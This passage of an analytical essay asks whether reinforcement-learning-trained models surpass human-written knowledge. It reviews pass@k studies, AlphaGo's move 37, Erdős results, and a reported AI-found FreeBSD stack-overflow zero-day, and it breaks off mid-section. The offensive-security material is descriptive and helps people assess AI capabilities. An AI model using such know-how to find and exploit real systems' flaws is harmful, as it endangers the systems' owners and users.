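# Do reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning hack beyond what human text could teach them?

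## What is the imitation ceiling, and what would count as breaking it?

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers give it an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people, and adjust the model until it assigns a high probability to whatever comes next. The imitation ceiling is the supposed limit on the skills a model learns this way. A model that learned only from human writing would be unable to learn anything that people hadn't written down.

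Offensive security means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in. It is a good test of the idea because an attack either works or fails, and practitioners publish a great deal of their work in advisories, conference talks and step-by-step analyses of past attacks. Since 2024, the developers of the leading models have also trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program checks the outcome. The models' hacking results have improved sharply over the same period. Practice may have taken the models beyond what people have published, or it may have made them faster and more reliable at recombining it.

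### How the two kinds of training work

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If programmers who wrote a line of code continued it the same way 70 per cent of the time, a well-trained model gives that continuation a probability of about 70 per cent, whether or not it is good. A model at this stage of training is called a base model.

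Reinforcement learning starts from the base model and changes what counts as success. The model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the older form, the score came from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, replaced that network with a checking program and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the checker as a function $\mathcal{V}$ that takes a problem $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a reward $r = \mathcal{V}(x, y)$ of 0 or 1. Training then maximises the average reward over the model's own outputs. A reasoning model is one that has learned, largely through RLVR, to work through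 a long chain of thought before it answers or acts.

GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each attempt against its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the successes score about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6, so the update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

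RLVR's reward doesn't depend on whether a person has ever solved the problem the way the model did, so the objective doesn't tie the model to human text. But RLVR can only reinforce what the model already does sometimes, and at the start of training, what it does depends on the base model, which learned from human text.

### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the input or program that uses it for the attacker's benefit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about. An N-day is one that somebody has already disclosed or patched, though many systems may still run the vulnerable version.

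Fuzzing, the standard automated way to look for flaws, feeds a program many malformed inputs and records which ones crash it. Fuzzers find zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, without any training on text about security, so discovering one is by itself weak evidence that the finder went beyond human technique.

Turning a crash into a break-in also takes several more steps. The attacker first turns the flaw into a primitive, a reusable capability such as reading memory that should be off limits. The program may also run in a sandbox, which restricts what it can access, so an attacker who takes over one browser tab still cannot open the user's files. Escaping the sandbox usually takes another vulnerability. An exploit chain combines several vulnerabilities or primitives in sequence to reach a goal that none of them could reach alone.

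All of this can be put into words and symbols. *What is the AGI in Offensive Security?* (2026) uses that fact to argue formally that a language model with enough data, capacity and training can approximate an attacker's strategy. It treats system descriptions, inputs and outputs as strings, and the strategy as a computable function from the history so far to the next input. If the argument holds, a language model could in principle contain any hacking skill. The ceiling argument is instead about where the skill would come from.

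### The argument for a ceiling

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is an essay for an MIT Press book by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They grant that imitation reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but argue that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman ability across many important subjects. One reason they give is that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. The other is that existing human data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies.

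A pure imitator also inherits the mistakes of the people it imitates. Silver and Sutton imagine that an agent that learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago would explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses and running experiments, and reading more of the same text would not have been enough.

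Human judges can impose a ceiling too, even on a model that learns by reinforcement. If an expert scores a plan before anyone carries it out, the model cannot discover a strategy better than the expert can recognize. Silver and Sutton instead want "grounded" rewards, which come from an action's consequences. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from around a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

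Hacking fits this picture. A senior colleague might mark down a bizarre plan, but if the plan works, the target still crashes or leaks its secret file. However, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is a position essay by Silver and Sutton, who have long been committed to reinforcement learning, and its evidence is a set of successes in closed worlds with exact rules. They concede that the earlier game-playing agents never moved from simulation to open-ended problems. Given this evidence, they are right to use the word "likely" in their claim about imitation.

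### Why prediction can exceed its teachers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, disputed the ceiling argument two years before that essay appeared. His *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) holds that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the page chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, a model predicting the results section of a scientific paper has to predict findings that the researchers themselves may have been unable to guess beforehand.

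Security writing is full of such text. An advisory may print a piece of code and then name a flaw in it that took someone weeks to find. To predict the named flaw from the code, a model has to find it in one reading. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to improve even after it matches the skill of the person who wrote the advisory.

That pressure may not produce the abilities it rewards. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that what the loss function would reward "tells you very little about what the system will do". No language model learns to factor large numbers from lists of products, however much the loss would fall if it did. Another commenter, following the AI researcher Yann LeCun, pointed out that producing a long text differs from predicting one token, because each token the model generates takes it a little further from the human writing it was trained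 on, and later text builds on early mistakes. This matters for exploits, which take many dependent steps. Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that human text *must* cap a predictor at human level, but it provides no estimate of how far above that level any actual model gets.

Chess provides a measurement, though only from small models of an older generation. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online chess games. The games came from a pool of about a billion, excluding players above a set rating. The models saw no ratings or boards and were not told the rules. One model was trained only on players rated up to 1000, and another only on players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500 at a lower temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely options.

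The explanation is that sampling at low temperature works like a vote among the players. If 40 per cent of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six different blunders, a faithful imitator plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. Near zero temperature, it always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one because each blunder attracts only 10 per cent of players.

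Zhang and colleagues also proved that the temperature matters. In their idealised setting, where every expert labels the same kinds of input, the perfect imitator's output is the plain average of the experts' behaviour:

$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Its expected reward is then the average of theirs, which cannot exceed that of the best expert. Lowering the temperature removes this limit under certain conditions, for instance when each expert performs well on different inputs and acts at random on the rest. Security work resembles this case, since browser specialists are seldom also cryptographers.

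However, the method depends on the experts putting some real weight on the best action. Averaging out their errors can make a model steadier than any of them, but it gives the model no way to find a move that none of them would consider. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its data, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its games.

### Three claims under one word

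People who argue about the ceiling often mean different things by it, and evidence against one version may not count against another, so it helps to name the versions.

- *The skill ceiling*: the model performs no better than the best human whose work it learned from.
- *The record ceiling*: the model uses no technique that is absent from what people have written.
- *The sampling ceiling*: after reinforcement learning, the model produces nothing that its base model could not have produced in many tries.

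The chess models broke a skill ceiling by exceeding the rating of the strongest player in their data, but there was no sign that they made moves unlike those humans play. Conversely, a model might find an attack that nobody has published and still be a worse hacker overall than a good specialist.

The sampling ceiling compares a model with its own earlier self, and human authors do not enter into it. Researchers test it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

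$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A solution that turns up on average once in 10,000 attempts has about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing in 256 attempts and about a 63 per cent chance in 10,000. Under Cai and colleagues' test, the boundary has moved if the trained model can solve problems that the base model left unsolved with the same large number of attempts. That number has to be realistic because, as Yue and colleagues note, even random tokens would produce the right answer given astronomically many tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for right answers that follow from wrong reasoning, and proposes counting an answer only if the reasoning is right too. This objection is somewhat weaker for exploits, since a working attack that is at all complex is much harder to guess than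 the number at the end of a mathematics problem.

The sampling ceiling needs separate treatment because a base model may almost never complete a long attack, even one made up of familiar steps. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, all of them in textbooks, and the base model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It would complete the attack about once in ten billion tries. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model by teaching it to chain skills it already has (try, check, revise, try again) into sequences that the base model would hardly ever produce. A model trained this way would break the sampling ceiling without using any technique from outside the record.

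Conversely, a base model left to run long enough may produce something unpublished, because random combinations of existing ideas are sometimes new.

### A scale of novelty

Most people who ask whether a model has done something new have the record ceiling in mind. Novelty comes in degrees, and the scale below runs from the least novel to the most.

| Grade | What the model does | Example in security | Type of creativity |
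|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Reproduces a known answer | Rebuilding a published exploit for an N-day | None |
| Transfer | Applies a known pattern to new code | Spotting a familiar coding mistake in a program that nobody had checked for it | Exploratory |
| Recombination | Joins known techniques in a new way | A chain of standard primitives against a target that no one has written up | Combinational |
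| New technique | Attacks a known kind of target by an unpublished method | Return-oriented programming (2007), which strings together scraps of a program's own code where the system forbids running code from outside | Exploratory, or transformational |
| New class | Attacks something that nobody had treated as open to attack | Spectre (2018), which recovers secrets from the traces a processor leaves when it guesses ahead | Transformational |

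The last column borrows from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) divides creativity into three types. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity works within a set of rules, such as a style of painting or a theory of molecules, and may find possibilities that no one has found before. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, so that ideas become possible which nobody could have had before. Her example is the chemist Kekulé, who had to drop the assumption that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring. Discovering Spectre similarly required dropping the assumption that a correct program on a working processor does not leak secrets.

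Boden's types fit the scale only loosely. She does not rank them as the scale does, and she admits that no clear line separates exploration from transformation, since even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before. The border between a new technique and a new class is blurred for the same reason, and people will disagree about particular cases.

She also warns against dismissing the humbler types. In her account, most of the historic work of professional artists and scientists is exploratory, and Shakespeare's images are combinations. When a hacking model chains old techniques in a new way, the human record contains each technique but not the chain. If we didn't count that as breaking the ceiling, we would have to apply the same rule to people, and much of what human specialists publish would fall under the ceiling too.

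Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and this distinction is more useful for grading. For a language model, the first kind would be an answer missing from its training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect. The second kind is hard to confirm because intelligence agencies and exploit brokers hold techniques they never publish, so a literature search can only show that a method is unpublished. It is sensible to compare each case with what was public before the model's training data ended, and to give it the lowest grade that explains the result.

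### Move 37, and its counterpart in an exploit

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, at the board game Go and won four games out of five. Its 37th move in the second game startled the commentators. According to Google, DeepMind's parent company, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". It remains the clearest example of a machine departing from how humans play, because the program's design shows where human habit stopped guiding its moves.

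Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe that design as it stood some months before the match. One network learned from 30 million positions in human games to predict the next move, and guessed right 57 per cent of the time. The researchers made a copy of it and improved the copy by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself. From the improved copy's games they trained a value network, which estimates from a position who will win. During play, AlphaGo explored possible continuations and at each step followed the move with the highest sum

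$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

$P$ is the probability that the human-trained network gives to move $a$ in position $s$, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $Q$ is the average result of trying it, as estimated by the value network and fast simulated games. The search rarely tries a move with a tiny $P$ at first, but the bonus for popular moves shrinks as the search revisits them. If the search then tries the neglected move and it leads to good positions, its $Q$ rises and the search keeps returning to it. AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most. Human imitation therefore determines where AlphaGo looks first, but what it learned from the outcomes of games can lead it to choose a different move.

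Google gives the source of the 1-in-10,000 figure only as "our data", which probably means the network trained on human games. Such low odds don't show that a move is beyond human play, since Lee Sedol won the fourth game with a 78th move for which Google quotes the same odds. To count as breaking the ceiling, a move must be good as well as rare, and there must be a reason to think its quality came from something other than imitation.

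Move 37 also looks different under each version of the ceiling. AlphaGo broke the skill ceiling by beating one of the best players alive. The move went against the record of human play but stayed within the rules of Go, which makes it exploratory in Boden's sense. It did not break the sampling ceiling, because at odds of 1 in 10,000, a pure imitator that drew 10,000 moves for that position would more likely than not have drawn it at least once, though it would have had no way to tell that the move was good.

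An exploit involves decisions instead of numbered moves: which component to attack, what primitive to build from a flaw, how to get past a defence. For the matching measurement, researchers would pick the decisive one, give the base model the same code and findings up to that point, sample several thousand continuations, and count how many take the route that eventually worked. They would have to sort the continuations by idea, because the same plan can be worded in countless ways and the probability of any exact text is close to zero. They would also put the same situation to human specialists who had not seen the answer, and search the literature for precedents. Then they would run the reinforcement-trained model from the same point, with the same number of tries and the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and step limit.

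An exploit would be a move 37 if it works, the trained model chooses it often, the base model and the specialists almost never choose it, and the literature has no precedent for it. If the base model already chose the route one time in twenty, reinforcement learning strengthened an existing habit. If the base model almost never chose it but the specialists often did, training supplied a skill that people have and the model had failed to learn from their writing.

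Parts of this test have been done for mathematics. Yue and colleagues measured the probability that a base model assigns to the reasoning of its reinforcement-trained version, and concluded that this reasoning was already within the range of what the base model would produce. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on the strongest hacking models because the companies that build them don't release the base models. Even with access, a low success rate over a whole attack might only reflect that base models use tools poorly, not whether they could come up with the exploit, which is a good reason to measure at the single decision. Without access, the evidence about a particular exploit is limited to how it works, what had been published before it, and how much help the model had.

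## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to do what its base model could not?

Reinforcement learning raises a model's average score. The trained model might be solving problems that its base model could not, or it might be solving more reliably the problems that its base model sometimes solved. Researchers have tested this sampling ceiling mostly on mathematics and programming, using small open models whose base versions anyone can download.

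### What one update does

Suppose the model has made 16 attempts at a training problem, each earning a reward of 1 or 0, and GRPO has scored them against one another. The update then moves the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in the direction

$$\frac{\hat{A}_1 g_1 + \hat{A}_2 g_2 + \dots + \hat{A}_{16}\, g_{16}}{16},$$

where $\hat{A}_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $g_i$ is the direction that makes the model more likely to write that attempt again (the gradient of the logarithm of its probability). A negative score reverses the direction.

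If a fraction $p$ of the group succeeds, each success scores about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure about $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. One success in 16 therefore scores +3.9, while eight successes in 16 score +1 each, so GRPO rewards rare successes heavily. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero, so the model learns only from problems that it solves in some attempts but not all.

Suppose the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries. The chance that a group of 16 contains a success is

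$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%,$$

so the model would have to meet the problem about 63 times, on average, before it learned anything from it. For an even chance of one success, the group would need about 690 attempts.

Even when a rare token leads to success, training raises its probability slowly. Many implementations stop pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by a fixed proportion within an update, commonly 20 per cent. With that limit, a token with a probability of 50 per cent can rise to 60 per cent in one update, but a token at 0.1 per cent can rise only to 0.12 per cent.

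This arithmetic doesn't prove there is a ceiling, because practice on easier problems may teach the model something that applies to the hard one, raising its success rate until groups start to contain successes. The experiments test whether this happens often enough to matter.

Yue and colleagues offer a reason to expect less from reinforcement learning in language models than in AlphaGo's successors, which improved without an obvious limit. A Go program chooses among a few hundred moves and can learn from scratch, because even a game between two very weak players has a winner. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, thousands of times in a row, and random tokens almost never form a correct solution. Training therefore has to start from a base model that already writes sensible attempts. But the attempts available to learn from then depend on the base model's habits, and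 most attempts that stray far from those habits are nonsense and receive no reward.

### Measuring a model's reach

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, depends on a success rate that researchers can't observe directly. They draw $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The ratio is the share of selections of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 56 of them include neither correct attempt. Pass@5 is then $1 - 56/252$, or about 78 per cent. Putting the observed rate of 20 per cent into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 67 per cent, and on average this method underestimates pass@k.

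Suppose a base model solves a certain problem 2 per cent of the time. In 256 tries, it succeeds at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99 per cent. If training raises the single-try rate to 60 per cent, the model needs only five tries to reach about the same probability. That is a large improvement for anyone who pays for the tries or needs the first one to be right. By the pass@k test, though, the model has not learned to solve anything new, because the base model could already solve the problem.

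The far end of a pass@k curve needs careful reading. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any of the $n$ attempts succeeded and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, so the last point is the share of problems solved at least once. One of their tests, the 2024 AIME (an American school mathematics competition), has only 30 problems, so one lucky attempt on an otherwise unsolved problem raises the last point by 3.3 percentage points.

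### Evidence that training only sharpens

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues published a comparison of base models with versions of the same models trained by RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Each base model and its trained version answered the same questions up to 1,024 times each, under the same settings. The trained models scored higher with one try, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics tests as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries.

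The researchers themselves also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it throughout training. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 try | Practice problems, 256 tries | Unseen problems, 1 try | Unseen problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
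| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, the model gained almost as much on unseen problems as on those it practised. After that, it gained another 16 points on the practice problems but only 3 on the unseen ones, where its reach shrank by more than 4 points. Five other reinforcement-learning algorithms gave results similar to GRPO's.

Lists of individual problems show the same pattern. On the AIME test, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Programming is closer to hacking, and a program that passes every test is hard to produce by luck. In one block of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved. However, the starting models for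 programming weren't strictly base models, because their developers had already tuned them to follow instructions or to imitate a reasoning model.

Some of the supporting evidence is thinner. Yue and colleagues measured probabilities to show that the trained model's reasoning lay within its base model's range, but they used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a more telling result. A 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, beat its base model at every number of tries. A model that small could therefore learn skills that reinforcement learning had not produced.

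### Counting gains and losses

If training makes ten problems solvable and ten others unsolvable, pass@k stays the same. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore sorted individual questions by which of the two models, base or trained, solved them at least once. They allowed up to 8,192 tries per question in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles.

Their main subject was ProRL, a training recipe from Nvidia that runs reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and uses several methods to keep the model exploring. This makes it a good test of the reply that earlier experiments stopped too soon. The second version of ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved 2,388, and neither solved 793.

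One puzzle is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. On a hard version, the trained model got 96 per cent right in one try and the starting model 12 per cent. With 2,048 tries both got everything right, so training had made the model much more reliable at something it could already do. On a puzzle that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model got 28 per cent right in one try and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 tries the starting model was ahead by 40 per cent to 30. On three other tasks, including another colouring puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of tries tested. On those tasks, reinforcement learning does seem to have taught the model to solve problems that the starting model could not.

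Chance accounts for some of these changes. A question that a model solves on average once in 8,192 tries will go unsolved in more than a third of runs of 8,192 tries, so two identical models would often get different results on it. But chance should add roughly equally to gains and losses, so it can't explain why there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

A bigger difficulty is that the small starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore measures what a further round of reinforcement learning adds, and cannot show what reinforcement learning would add to a model trained only on human writing.

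Wu and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, every model they tested stopped solving more questions than it started solving, though the gap was small in the larger models. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 16 questions it had not solved before and failed 23 it had previously solved. They also trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learning copy solved 41 per cent of questions in a single try, and the imitation copy solved 36 per cent. With 256 tries per question, the imitation copy solved 67 per cent, the original model 63 per cent and the reinforcement-learning copy 55 per cent.

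The losses follow from the update rule. When the model has several ways to approach a problem, training favours the one that succeeds most often, and the others become rarer even if one of them is the only way to solve a different problem. This is usually a good trade in mathematics, where each question has one right answer, but it would be a worse one for a model that needs an unusual idea to hack its task.

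### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some of the base models' successes after many tries may be lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* tests for this with CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of pass@k that also requires a correct chain of thought. It compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every number of tries up to 1,024, on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The 2025 exam is better evidence because it came out after the base model's training data ended.

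The advantage didn't appear on every test. On two easier tests the base model soon found correct solutions too, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement, perhaps because it had been trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The same work gives a proof of why a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sound chain of thought leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that a faulty one does, and $p_c$ the share of chains that are sound. In a large group, the average score of a sound chain is

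$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever sound reasoning works more often than faulty reasoning. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.1 and one chain in ten is sound, a sound chain scores about +1.9 on average and a faulty one −0.2. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the checker looks only at answers.

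But the proof assumes that the group contains both successes and failures, so it doesn't apply to a problem the model never solves. It explains how a model that sometimes reasons well comes to do so more often.

The measurements also depend on a judge. There were too many chains of thought for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model marked each one several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Yue and colleagues had people read the chains, but for only about forty of the hardest problems that the models solved, far fewer than the AI judge covered. Before reinforcement learning, the models produced at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems, seven of eight problems with pictures, and five of the six AIME problems that the readers could judge. This suggests that lucky guesses were a minor factor.

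Code should be a better test, but the results on code conflict. Nvidia researchers reported that a model from their AceReason-Nemotron family kept its lead over its starting model on a set of recent programming problems. Wu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on a broader set of non-mathematical tasks, including code, and counted 23 gains and 47 losses.

### Training that aims at the boundary

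Setlur and Kumar accept that reinforcement learning often only sharpens what the base model does, and they attribute this to the way people usually set it up. If the chains of thought are short, the problems are all of one kind and the reward is only 0 or 1, the model can most easily increase its reward by repeating whatever already works. Each success makes similar attempts more common, which produces more successes of the same kind. Other researchers have improved scores on easy mathematics tests by rewarding a model for its confidence or its formatting, which can't have taught it any mathematics. Setlur and Kumar note that such rewards have shown little promise on harder tests.

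They expect training to chain a model's skills together when the model is better at checking an answer than at producing one. Longer attempts then contain more rounds of checking and revising and succeed more often, so training makes attempts longer. In an earlier experiment, they rewarded useful intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The resulting model solved many problems that its starting model had failed to solve in 256 tries, while the usual method of rewarding only the final answer rarely achieved this. Much of this evidence comes from their own work, but the condition they describe fits hacking well, because it is far easier to see that an exploit has worked than to write one.

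The curriculum study by Cai and colleagues, from June 2026, targets the groups in which every attempt fails. The researchers first gave the model 256 tries at each training problem to find the ones it could barely solve and the ones it couldn't solve at all. They took ten of each kind, all near the limit of what the model could solve, and trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to those 20. Then they ran ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that included the hard ones. They went through this cycle three times, measuring what the model could now solve at the start of each round.

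Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had failed 538 problems between them, and 226 of these became solvable. Since 350 problems were unsolved after training, the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 that the base models could. That is about six gains for every loss, close to the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found.

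The study is limited evidence about reinforcement learning for two reasons. The new ideas may have come from the teacher, and the main comparison doesn't include a model that imitated the teacher but had no reinforcement learning afterward. If imitating a few dozen written solutions first enabled the model to solve the hard problems, then reinforcement learning only made it solve them reliably.

The base models' scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five is the same DeepSeek model that served as the judge for CoT-Pass@K, and here it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems in one try and only 17 per cent in 256 tries. Something in the set-up probably lowered its score, perhaps a tight limit on the length of its answers. If so, the model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems when given enough space to finish. The counts also disagree with the percentages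 that the researchers report for all five models, so they are only rough.

### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

The models in these experiments have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the training runs were short, and most of the problems were ones a model answers in a single response. The systems with the strongest hacking results are much larger, have had far more reinforcement learning, and work by running commands and reading the output.

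A larger base model has more skills for training to sharpen, so a frontier model could improve dramatically without learning to do anything its base model could not. But feedback during the task gives a model information that neither its base model nor its training text contained. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such feedback may be one reason RLVR stayed within the base model's limits, and that training with many rounds of interaction might help a model exceed them.

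The small-model results show that a steep rise in benchmark scores after reinforcement learning is not, by itself, a sign that the model has learned to do anything its base model couldn't. They also make the strong version of the sampling-ceiling claim hard to defend, because even a 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded the ceiling on a few puzzles.

### Open problems in mathematics

Researchers can use unsolved math problems to test whether a frontier model's solutions are new, even without access to its base model. If no person has solved a problem, the model cannot have copied the solution from human text. A computer can verify every step of a proof if the model writes it in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

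Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reports that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine describes a solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. The branch was already in the human record, so the solution at least recombined existing mathematics in a way that mathematicians found useful.

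OpenAI announced ten more advances on 1 August, all from Astra, a model it had not yet released. They came with Lean proofs, which remove the need to trust the model, but mathematicians must still confirm that each formal statement matches the original question (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An earlier episode shows why that care is necessary. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions already in the literature that the standard list of the problems had missed.

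A list of successes also gives little indication of how often a model succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI admitted to failures on other major problems but didn't disclose how many there were or how much human guidance Astra had.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, introduced a test that counts the failures. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the list of Erdős problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help, and gets one attempt with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of five AI systems in the first round, solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent).

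By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI (2026). All the solutions appeared after June 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers give for any tested model, so Astra can't have memorised the proofs it found. The problems were chosen for their difficulty, so a low score on them is weak evidence about Astra's chances on easier open problems.

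These results count against the idea that a language model can only reproduce what people have written, at least for whole solutions. They don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because Astra also differs from older models in its size and pre-training data, and 72 hours of work with a proof checker allows a lot of trial and error, in which a rare idea needs to turn up only once. To separate these causes, OpenAI could give Astra's base model the same problems, tools and budget. One try at each problem would cost at most about $20,000, but 256 tries, as in the small-model studies, could cost more than $5 million.

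## When a model finds an unreported bug, is that discovery or recall?

An unreported bug resembles an open problem in mathematics because a model has no published answer to copy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relied on this in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that tests built on old vulnerabilities make it hard to tell skill from memory. When they asked the model to attack known flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system), it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They argue that nobody has written about a zero-day (an unreported bug), so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine".

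This argument rules out the possibility that the model read about this bug in this program. But programmers copy code between projects and repeat each other's mistakes, so the model may have read about the same mistake in another program. Someone may also have reported the bug where the researchers didn't look, just as the Erdős solutions that GPT-5 seemed to have found were already in the literature.

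### A bug with a twin

Anthropic's most detailed example comes from FreeBSD, a free operating system often used on servers. The flaw, listed as CVE-2026-4747 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, is in code that FreeBSD uses to share files over a network. Before the server accepts a request, it checks a signature, which involves rebuilding part of the message in a 128-byte buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. After a 32-byte header, the code copies in the sender's credentials, which can be up to 400 bytes long, without checking that they fit into the remaining 96 bytes. This stack buffer overflow, one of the oldest kinds of vulnerability, lets the sender write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer, over data that determines what the program does next.

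Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and built a working attack on its own.

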